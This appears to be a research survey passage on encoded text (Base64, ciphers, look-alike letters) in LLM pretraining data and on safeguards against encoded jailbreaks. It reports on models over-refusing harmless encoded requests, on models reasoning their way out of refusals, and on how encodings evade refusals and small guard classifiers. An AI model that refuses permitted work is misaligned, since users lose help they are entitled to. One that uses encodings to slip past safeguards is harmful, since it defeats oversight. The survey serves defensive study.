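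Variants of an encoding cause further errors. One version of Base64 that CyberChef recognises uses full stops, underscores and hyphens in place of plus signs, slashes and equals signs. A decoder built only for the standard alphabet would reject text encoded this way.

Cory and Küpper are more cautious. They decode a string only if it fits a strict Base64 pattern and the result is mostly printable text. Otherwise, they leave it unchanged. This suits a web corpus, where many long strings are keys or file names, but it misses damaged Base64. If the first character of a Base64 string is missing, every later character shifts within its group of four and the string decodes to garbage. A program can recover most of the message by trying four starting points.

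People also encode text more than once. Two layers of Base64, for example, turn the proverb's 27 characters into 48. CyberChef checks each decoded result for another encoding and repeats this up to a set depth. Checking a few common encodings at each layer takes little compute, but broader searches grow quickly with depth. CyberChef's intensive mode tries 262 simple changes to the bytes of each result, so trying them all at two layers would give 68,644 combinations.

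Some strings will remain unreadable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (2023) notes that writers of malicious code also encrypt strings or split them into fragments, which a pattern search may miss.

### Separating text from binary data

Many file types begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, which lets a program recognise and discard images and fonts. Checking for valid UTF-8 removes most other binary data, but it also removes text stored in older character encodings. chardet's *How It Works* describes a tool that could recover some of this text. The tool starts with quick checks that can identify the encoding, such as looking for a marker at the start of the data, then moves on to statistics and gives a confidence value.

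Email attachments are harder to handle because a Base64 attachment may decode to a PDF or a word-processor file, which is binary data with readable text inside. A developer who discards all binary data loses that text, so the program should extract it first. Executable programs should go to a malware scanner, because a classifier trained on prose can't assess them.

### Classifying text and recording a label

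Once the text is readable, an ordinary harmful-content classifier such as HarmFormer can score it. The classifier also needs the surrounding page, since a decoded list of quantities could come from a cooking recipe or from instructions for something dangerous.

The page may also show why someone encoded the text. *Profiler* (2022), a study of phishing detection, used a collection of phishing emails whose bodies had been encoded to reduce the risk of anyone opening a live link. The decoded text is harmful, but the collection exists to help stop phishing.

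A useful label would therefore need at least six fields. The example below is for an imaginary tutorial that quotes the proverb in Base64.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Characters 1,204–1,239 | Allows action on the passage without deleting the page |
| Encoding | Base64, one layer | Lets others repeat the decoding |
| Confidence in decoding | 0.99 | Separates readable text from failed attempts |
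| Harm category | None | Allows different treatment for different harms |
| Purpose of the page | Tutorial | Separates teaching and research from promotion of harm |
| Plain text alongside | Yes | Shows whether the content is also present in readable form |

The position should refer to the original document. Cory and Küpper keep the original and the decoded message, and link each annotation to the original so that others can check it.

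A string that a program can't decode should have the harm category "unknown". Labeling it safe would repeat the mistake of counting a model's failure to understand as a safe response. The plain-text field matters because deleting an encoded passage achieves little if the same harmful text appears in English in the next paragraph.

A label file containing the decoded text of every harmful passage would also be a security risk, because it would gather dangerous material in one convenient place. Developers could store only each passage's position and encoding in the main label file and restrict access to the decoded text.

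### Human and model annotators

Human annotators need to see the decoded text because they can only guess what a Base64 string means. They also need the original page and the decoding program's confidence score. A wrong decoding can look like harmless nonsense, and without the score an annotator may not realise that the program has failed.

Language models can label millions of passages, but an ordinary program should do the decoding. A Base64 decoder is exact, whereas a language model may produce fluent text that isn't what the passage encodes. The model is more useful for judging what the decoded text means and why it is on the page.

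Cory and Küpper divide this judgement into smaller tasks. A model first decides which kinds of personal information a message contains, then finds the exact values. In a final review, a model checks the existing annotations against the message and corrects missed values, wrong categories and wrong boundaries. A separate program checks that every label belongs to the agreed list. They divide the work this way because models make more mistakes when they have to identify the information and mark its boundaries in a single step.

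Model annotators can make consistent errors. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) used several small models to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers and GPT-4o-mini scored as 0. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged an article about motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Human annotators should therefore check a random sample of the passages a model has labelled, including those it labelled safe.

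### An illustrative calculation

Errors at each step add up. As an invented example, suppose that 10 million documents in a corpus contain encoded language and that 10,000 of them are harmful. The detector finds 90 per cent of the 10 million, the decoder recovers 80 per cent of those, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of the harmful decoded texts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
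|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Detected | 9,000 | 8,991,000 |
| Decoded | 7,200 | 7,192,800 |
| Flagged | 6,480 | 71,928 |

The process finds 65 per cent of the harmful documents, but only 8.3 per cent of the documents it flags are harmful. Most flags are false alarms, even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

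The next table shows the effect of improving one step at a time.

| Improvement | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,480 | 71,928 | 8.3% |
| Detect every document | 7,200 | 79,920 | 8.3% |
| Decode every detected document | 8,100 | 89,910 | 8.3% |
| Flag every harmful decoded text | 7,200 | 71,928 | 9.1% |
| Cut false alarms to 0.1% | 6,480 | 7,193 | 47.4% |

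Better decoding finds the most additional harmful documents, but it doesn't improve precision, because it recovers harmless documents at the same rate. Reducing false alarms is the most valuable improvement overall, and a developer could do this by running a stronger classifier on the 78,408 flagged documents. If that classifier kept 95 per cent of the harmful documents and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, precision would rise to 81 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, since different classifiers often misclassify the same documents.

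The calculation also assumes that harmful and harmless documents are equally easy to detect. People who want to hide harmful text may choose less common encodings. If the detector found only half of the harmful documents, the process would flag 3,600 of them, and precision would fall to 4.8 per cent.

Measuring these rates on a real corpus would be difficult. In the original example, about one in 2,800 unflagged documents is harmful (3,520 in total), so an annotator who read 10,000 random unflagged documents would expect to find only three or four harmful ones. Researchers could instead plant harmless encoded passages in the corpus and count how many the program finds and decodes. This would take much less work, but it would test only the encodings they thought to include.

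### The cost of annotation

Computing costs would be low if a simple program selected the passages for a large model to read. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are roughly 65 trillion characters. If one processor core can search 100 million characters a second, the search would take about 180 hours on one core or three hours on 64.

If each of the 7.2 million decoded documents contains 1,000 tokens, including the surrounding text, a classifier with 70 billion parameters would need about 10²¹ operations to process them all. Training a model of the same size on FineWeb would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the classifier would add 0.016 per cent to the training compute. Classifying ten times as many documents would add 0.16 per cent, and classifying the whole corpus would add about 33 per cent.

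Human review would be the larger expense. At two minutes each, reviewing the 78,408 flagged documents would take about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Reviewing every decoded document would take 240,000 hours.

### Choosing what to do with a labelled passage

A developer can use the same label in several ways.

| Action | What the model trains on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
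| Delete the document | Nothing from the page | Loses harmless text |
| Mask the passage | The rest of the page | May leave the same content in plain text |
| Tag the passage | The passage and a warning | False alarms weaken the meaning of the tag |
| Rewrite the passage | A safer version in plain language | Errors can make harmful content easier to read |
| Keep the passage | The original | Leaves anything harmful it can teach |

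Low precision can be acceptable when flagged documents are deleted. In the example, deleting every flagged document would remove about 11 harmless documents for each harmful one, but only 0.7 per cent of all the harmless documents with encoded language. Deleting every document with encoded language would remove 999 harmless documents for each harmful one.

Masking loses less text because the rest of the page stays in the corpus. Rathi and Radford masked individual tokens, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar practice of redacting some content and scrubbing sensitive personal information.

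Tags need much higher precision. If 11 of every 12 tagged documents are harmless, the model can't learn that the tag means harm.

Rewriting can also make harmful text far easier for a model to learn from. In the example, the program decodes 720 harmful documents that the classifier then fails to flag. If a developer replaced every encoded passage with its plain text, the passages in those documents would become ordinary English. It would be safer to rewrite only the flagged passages and leave the others encoded.

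### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps harmful text in the corpus and marks it with a tag. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reduces toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code, using models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

The researchers used automatic tools to score each sentence or line of code and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model learned to predict both the tags and the text, including what kind of text follows each tag. When the researchers started generation with the "good" tag, the output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model.

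Filtering also worked well, but of all the methods, it moved the model's output furthest from that of a much larger model on the personal-information and code tasks. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on general language tests. It worked better when the tags were present from the start. On personal information, the model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags in only the second half (lower is better).

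Encoded text must be decoded before it is scored. A toxicity classifier that can't read Base64 would probably put a "good" tag on a harmful encoded sentence, and the model would learn to treat it as acceptable. An "unread" tag for strings the program can't decode might avoid this, but nobody appears to have tested one.

### Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting, tags and examples of refusal in the same pretraining run. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks.

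The researchers first trained a small harmful-content classifier on a sample of web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored from 0 (safe) to 5. They also had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model score each page, and kept the higher of its score and the classifier's. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more safe ones.

The researchers then used the scores to create new training text:

- **Rewriting:** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with lower harm scores in formats such as lectures and podcasts, adding context and explaining the risks. One page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten collection has more than 100 billion tokens.
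- **Refusals:** A model turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone asks for harmful help and receives a polite refusal with a reason.
- **Moral education:** Llama 3.1 8B turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is harmful.

They also inserted copies of a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, equal to about 5 per cent of its length. As the model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam checks at each step how likely the model is to produce the tag after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then chooses among the rest as usual.

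The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful response. The last column is for models that were safety-trained and then trained further on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but can weaken safety training.

| Model | After pretraining | After safety training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| New training text | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
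| New training text, tags and SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

The three models differed widely after pretraining. Safety training nearly eliminated the differences, but they returned after the mathematics training. The average score for general ability was 42.8 per cent with ordinary pretraining and 42.9 per cent with all the new text. The final rate of harmful responses was about 30 per cent when the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, and about 8 per cent when they used them in pretraining.

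Filtering alone made the models less safe. After mathematics training, a model trained only on pages with a score of 0 gave harmful responses 43.8 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points more than the ordinary model. Adding rewritten pages reduced the rate to 33.6 per cent, and adding refusals reduced it to 25.1. Moral education reduced it to 23.0 per cent according to the paper's chart, though the text gives 20.0. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues measured what their filtered models knew about biology, not whether they complied with requests, so their results do not contradict this finding.

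Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, repeated the experiment with different starting points. They began with safe text only and introduced the new text and tags after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, and the models given the new text and tags from 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. With SafeBeam, the tags worked best when introduced from the start.

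That timing could be a problem for encoded text. Early in training, a model probably can't decode Base64, so it might associate the tag with how the string looks instead of what it means. Including many harmless encoded passages without tags would help prevent this. SafeBeam also protects only systems that use it, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can turn it off.

### Confining harmful knowledge to removable parameters

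Filtering and tagging both depend heavily on finding the harmful text. Knowledge localization is meant to reduce that dependence by directing what a model learns about a subject into a small set of parameters that developers can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that does this by controlling how each text changes the model. During training, a gradient indicates how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. Gradient routing blocks or reweights some of these changes, depending on the text's label.

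Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. Text with a harmful label changes only the reserved parameters.
3. For text with a safe label, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Text without a confident label can change every parameter.
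5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The researchers tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove its ability in Spanish. When the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled. After removal, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, with their full effect.

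Shilov and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changes mostly those parameters. In a test with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did at the same level of general performance. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to match ordinary training's general performance.

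Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method called GRAM on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could keep the virology module for a trusted laboratory and remove it for everyone else. Training one model this way took a fifth of the computing needed to train five separately filtered models.

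When every document had a correct label, GRAM and filtering worked about equally well. The researchers then removed half of the labels from the data for an 800-million-parameter model. After filtering, the model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60 per cent, a clear improvement, though much of the knowledge remained. Roland and colleagues have not tested how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning or safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

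Encoded text would be a harder test because the missing labels would not be random. In the Spanish experiment, the missed stories resembled the labelled ones. If a classifier can't read Base64, it misses every Base64 document, and all the labelled examples are in plain text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes random label errors from systematic blind spots and tests gradient routing with the latter in reinforcement learning.

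Absorption might still work if the model represents a Base64 passage about viruses in the same way as a plain-text one. Rathi and Radford point out that gradient routing uses the model's own representations rather than an external classifier, and a large model may learn to decode text that a small classifier can't. The same shared representation would let the model use the encoded facts in plain language, so the method might work best where the danger is greatest. But a model could also memorise an encoded string in its ordinary parameters before it learned to decode, and removing the reserved parameters would not stop it from decoding the string later. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

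### Reasons to keep encoded text

Decoding is useful in ordinary programming and security work. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI tools for cybersecurity, explains that decoding Base64 in web traffic can reveal exposed passwords and keys, and that hexadecimal often appears in malware and recordings of network activity. Moderation needs decoding too. In *Profiler*, the researchers had to decode headers or bodies in two of the three email collections before they could look for phishing.

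Removing only the harmful encoded documents would hardly affect these skills, because almost all the relevant training examples would remain. Removing all encoded text could do more damage, though a model that can run code could still use an ordinary decoding program. False positives might also be concentrated in the most useful pages, such as malware reports and security tutorials. These pages discuss attacks in detail, so a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag them as harmful than it is to flag a page of encoded puzzle answers.

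Some researchers also argue that models benefit from seeing harmful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up as much as 25 per cent of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

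| Correction | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on toxic posts was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Probes also detected toxicity more accurately in a model trained with 4chan posts, which suggests it had learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left both models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering harmed general performance more in the model trained on toxic posts. The benefit from supervised fine-tuning was small, and steering worked less well when the share of toxic posts rose above 10 per cent.

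This result fits Maini and colleagues' finding that training only on safe pages made a model less safe, but it is a weak argument for keeping harmful encoded documents. The 4chan posts were in readable English and made up a tenth of the training data, while encoded text is rare and a model may not understand it during training. Toxicity is also a general style of writing that a model can learn to recognise and avoid, but recognising it better would not make a model forget a dangerous technical fact. A developer who wants a model to understand harmful text can provide readable examples with suitable context instead of relying on the Base64 text that happens to remain in the data.

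## What safeguards after pretraining can do about encoded text

Annotating a corpus limits what a model learns. After pretraining, a developer can also change how the model responds by widening its safety training, teaching it to reason before it answers, or adding classifiers that check requests and replies. Unlike corpus annotation, these safeguards can handle text that a user encodes after the model's release.

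### Safety training in many languages

To extend safety training to another form of text, a developer converts existing example requests into that form, pairs them with good answers and mixes them with ordinary instruction data. The examples should include harmless requests with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse everything in that form. When Li and colleagues added refusals to their training data, encoded examples reduced harmful answers to encoded requests far more than plain-text examples did. However, most research on converted examples uses translation.

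In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) started with 2,500 harmful English prompts and kept 500 for testing. A language model replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with labelled slots, translated the rest into up to 43 other languages, and filled the slots again. For example, "How do I hide [item] from [person]?" is harmful if the slots contain "a weapon" and "airport security", but harmless if they contain "a birthday present" and "my sister". Safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, and the templates also avoid this problem.

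Each prompt had three wordings per language, with up to five harmful versions of each. The researchers fine-tuned models on refusals of the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones, then applied direct preference optimization. They tested the models on requests based on a separate set of 200 harmful prompts, in up to 60 languages. The table gives percentages before and after both stages of training.

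| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer but worse at mathematics, and Olmo refused many more harmless requests. Fine-tuning alone raised Olmo's refusal rate on harmless requests to 28.4 per cent, and preference optimization then partly reversed the increase. These rates may be overestimates, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels they checked. Neuwinger and colleagues also report that safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included.

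*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs no example answers. It uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives a harmful request in both English and another language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the other language. The "student" receives only the request in the other language. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of an answer towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

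Some tokens matter more than others, because a few words near the start of an answer often decide whether it is a refusal. Qin and colleagues therefore weight each token by

w = (1 − H) × (1 − p)

where H is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher is nearly certain (H = 0.1) and the student disagrees (p = 0.2), the weight is 0.72. If the student already agrees (p = 0.9), it is 0.09. The researchers then rescale the weights across the whole answer.

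The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested ten languages. For Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate on one test fell from 21.2 to 2.0 per cent. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5 to 4.1 per cent. General knowledge and mathematics scores did not fall noticeably. When the researchers instead showed the teacher a ready-made refusal, the model's general knowledge score dropped from 48.2 to 18.6 per cent. The main results do not include refusals of harmless requests, so they do not show whether the model became too cautious.

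Qwen3 8B did much worse in Swahili, with a failure rate of 63.8 per cent after training. Invalid replies accounted for 57.1 points of that and unsafe ones for only 6.7, because the model writes Swahili poorly. Many of these replies would probably have counted as comprehension failures or indeterminate in Maddula's study.

### From languages to encodings

Self-distillation could work well for encodings because it depends on good translations, and a program can encode any request perfectly with very little compute. The teacher would receive both the plain and encoded versions of a request, while the student would receive only the encoded one. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

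Safety training with only English reasoning may also carry over more easily to encodings than to other languages. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* points out that reasoning models often reason in the language of the prompt, so this training may not match how they work in other languages. A model that decodes a Base64 request can keep reasoning in English.

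In other ways, success with languages is a poor guide to success with encodings. Languages have large amounts of natural text in the pretraining corpus, and related languages share words and grammar. Encodings share much less, and their number has no practical limit. Li and colleagues' main code replaced each letter with a fixed substitute, and 26 letters allow about 4 × 10²⁶ such codes. They also tested codes that replaced groups of letters or used substitutes of varying length. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 73.3 and 66.7 per cent of requests in these codes, close to the 67.7 per cent for the main code.

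The same model can respond very differently to two disguises, even when both are mild. Zhang and colleagues compared look-alike letters with Unicode's mathematical bold letters. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless | Bold, harmful | Bold, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 99 | 59 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 33 | 86 | 9 |
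| Tülu 3 8B | 93 | 51 | 44 | 6 |

Tülu refused 93 per cent of harmful requests written in look-alike letters but fewer than half of those written in bold letters, although it could read both. If behaviour varies this much between two ways of writing the same English words, a good result in Swahili is weak evidence of how a model will respond to harmful requests in Base64.

A developer can still train directly on common encodings such as Base64, hexadecimal and ROT-13. To find out whether the training also works on other encodings, researchers would have to leave some out of training and test on those, as the multilingual studies do with languages.

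### Reasoning before answering

Safety training that worked on meaning would not need an example in every form. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early attempt at this, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label or score training examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules themselves, in four steps:

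1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer keeps the good examples and deletes the rules from the prompts.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that can see the rules scores the answers.

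OpenAI illustrates the result with a ROT-13 request for help avoiding the police. o1 decodes the message letter by letter in its written reasoning, compares it with the policy on illegal activity, and refuses. The encoding makes little difference here because the model applies the rules to the decoded English.

One selected example can't show how reliably this happens. OpenAI also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't give separate results for encoded or non-English requests, or say whether the training data included any. If it included encoded requests, o1 may have learned to handle ROT-13 from examples instead of working it out from the rules.

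Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained Llama 3 8B to write out encoded requests in plain English before answering, and it became much safer on those requests. Because the model had only ordinary safety training, much of the benefit came from putting the request into a familiar form.

Other research suggests that models often have the necessary knowledge but don't use it consistently. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that models trained simply to refuse harmful requests struggled with unfamiliar kinds of attack. When the researchers sampled several answers to each request and kept the best, safety improved significantly, and it kept improving as they sampled more. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* concludes that refusal training relies on superficial shortcuts, and proposes training models to reason about safety instead.

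Reasoning does not remove this inconsistency. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six models that had not been trained to reason. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. Many of the harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight answers to each. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student. Small teachers also damaged general ability, and one 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

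The unsafe answers tended to resemble what the student would have written before the training, so Pathmanathan and Huang picked the one of the eight answers whose internal representation differed most from the original model's. On average, this reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on three tests. It also lowered scores by 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge, and the model had to write eight answers instead of one. These results are not specific to encoded text, but they suggest a model may decode a harmful request correctly, reason about the rules and still sometimes comply with it.

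The effect of safety training also depends on what the training examples contain. Jin, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared detailed safety rules with illustrative cases in open models. Referring to the rules made the models consistently less helpful and only sometimes safer, while training them to reason with cases made them safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that further training on harmless mathematics or coding problems can undo the benefit of safety training, with models reasoning their way out of refusing.

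### Classifiers on requests and replies

A developer can also run a separate classifier to check each request before the main model answers, or each reply before the user sees it. Li and colleagues suggest both as practical safeguards because stronger filtering by some commercial providers seemed to suppress the harmful behaviour the researchers had found elsewhere.

If a model can read an encoded form that its classifier cannot, that form is left unguarded. This mismatch is likely, because developers want classifiers to be cheap to run, which favors small models. Most of the nine guard models in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), a study of whether refusal-like wording misleads such classifiers, have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, could not decode Base64, while leading models decode it almost perfectly. The mismatch may grow whenever a developer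 upgrades the main model but not the classifier.

One remedy is to train the classifier on encoded text. A developer can encode labeled prompts and keep the labels, because encoding does not change the meaning. The training set needs both harmless and harmful prompts in each encoding. Even with balanced data, a small model may be unable to learn Base64 well enough to judge the content.

Decoding a request before classifying it avoids that problem for standard encodings. A program decodes the request exactly, and an ordinary classifier processes the result. A request is far shorter than a corpus, so the program can try many encodings on each one. It can also look for the unusually short tokens that Zychlinski and Kainan found in letter-shifted text.

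A fixed list of decoders can't cover a code that the user explains in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet learned Li and colleagues' code from examples in the prompt, so a classifier would have to do the same. The developer could have a copy of the main model write out the request in plain English, then pass that text to the classifier. This comes closest to matching the main model's decoding ability, but a language model can produce a fluent but wrong decoding.

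A model may also refuse to decode text. Maskey and colleagues compared how accurately models decoded harmless and harmful texts in four simple ciphers. On average, Claude decoded 71 per cent of harmless texts exactly but 46 per cent of harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's rate fell by only 6 points. The researchers treat the drop as a sign of refusal, and would prefer a model to recognise the harm and respond with discretion. If a model's only job is to decode text for a classifier, a refusal would leave the classifier without the text it is meant to classify.

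A classifier can check the reply to an encoded request more easily when the reply is in ordinary language, because it needs no decoding. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the models also answered in encoded text. A developer could block every reply that the classifier can't read, but that would also block harmless replies, such as a Base64 string that a programmer requested.

These safeguards require a moderate amount of computation for as long as the service runs. Larger models need more computation to read text, so an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads every request and reply adds about 11 per cent to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. Decoding the text with an ordinary program adds almost none.

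### Refusals of harmless encoded requests

All of these safeguards can fail by blocking too much, as happened with three Claude models on the harmless decoding tasks in *Base64Bench*.

Sometimes the words around an encoded message cause the refusal. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests in plain text and added the notice that normally came with encoded prompts. The share that Llama 3.1 8B refused rose from 10 to 83 per cent. Tülu's rate rose from 16 to 46 per cent and Mistral's from 1 to 12 per cent, while Qwen's hardly changed. Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed harmless requests inside wording typical of attacks. Refusals rose in six of eight models, from 3.5 to 31.1 per cent for Qwen3.5 27B, but fell in the other two.

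Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can reduce, but not eliminate, refusals of harmless encoded requests. The developers of Tülu 3 included such examples, written in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found that between the first and last stages of the model's training, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 45 to 16 per cent in plain text and also fell in look-alike letters, from 79 to 48 per cent.

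Standard tests of over-refusal would not have detected the remaining problem. Zhang and colleagues searched two widely used tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and found no mention of encoding in either. OpenAI measured o1's over-refusal with XSTest, so the model's good result does not show how it treated harmless encoded requests. Likewise, a developer who measures a classifier's false alarms only on plain prompts does not know how often it will block harmless encoded ones.

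Suppose a service receives 1,000 disguised requests, of which 10 are harmful. If it refused as often as Llama 3.1 8B did when requests were written in look-alike letters, it would block all 10 harmful requests and about 980 of the 990 harmless ones. If it first restored the ordinary letters and then refused at Llama's plain-text rates, it would block about nine harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. Restoring the text would therefore prevent about 880 refusals of harmless requests but let through about one more harmful request. Real users would probably see fewer refusals either way, because Zhang and colleagues chose harmless requests on the same themes as the harmful ones.

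### Comparison with corpus annotation

| Safeguard | Encoded text it covers | Main cost | If users download the weights | What it leaves in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider safety training | Forms in the training data, perhaps some others | Extra training and some lost ability | Stays in place, but further training can weaken it | Harmful knowledge and decoding ability |
| Reasoning | Forms that the model can decode | Longer answers | Users may turn it off or train it away | Harmful knowledge and decoding ability |
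| Classifiers | Forms that the classifier or a program can decode | A check on every conversation | Users can leave them out | Harmful knowledge and decoding ability |
| Annotation and filtering | Encoded documents that a program finds before training | One round of processing and human review | Stays in place | Decoding ability, but less harmful knowledge |

Annotating encoded documents gives little protection against encoded requests. A model that learned something dangerous from plain text can explain it in answer to a Base64 question, even if its corpus contained no harmful Base64. The most direct protection is to decode each request and classify the result, provided users can reach the model only through the developer's own systems. Reasoning can help with codes that no program recognises. The developer can update both safeguards after release, whereas adding a newly discovered encoding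 to a corpus filter helps only models trained later.

Safeguards added after pretraining are weaker for downloadable models, because users control the surrounding system. Users can choose not to run classifiers, and further training can undo safety training, as it did in Maini and colleagues' experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were pretrained on filtered data, were much harder to retrain because they lacked the knowledge. An encoded question can't retrieve a fact the model never learned, though the user can still supply that fact in the prompt.

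This advantage applies to knowledge more clearly than to behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI between pretraining and later training. The documents about badly behaved AI had some effect on closely related tests, but this effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the two kinds of document led to similar results. Maini and colleagues found longer-lasting effects from safer training text, but they used much smaller models and added the text during pretraining.

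For a developer releasing weights, the priority is therefore to filter dangerous facts out of plain text, where most copies probably are. Searching for encoded copies becomes worthwhile once that filter works well.
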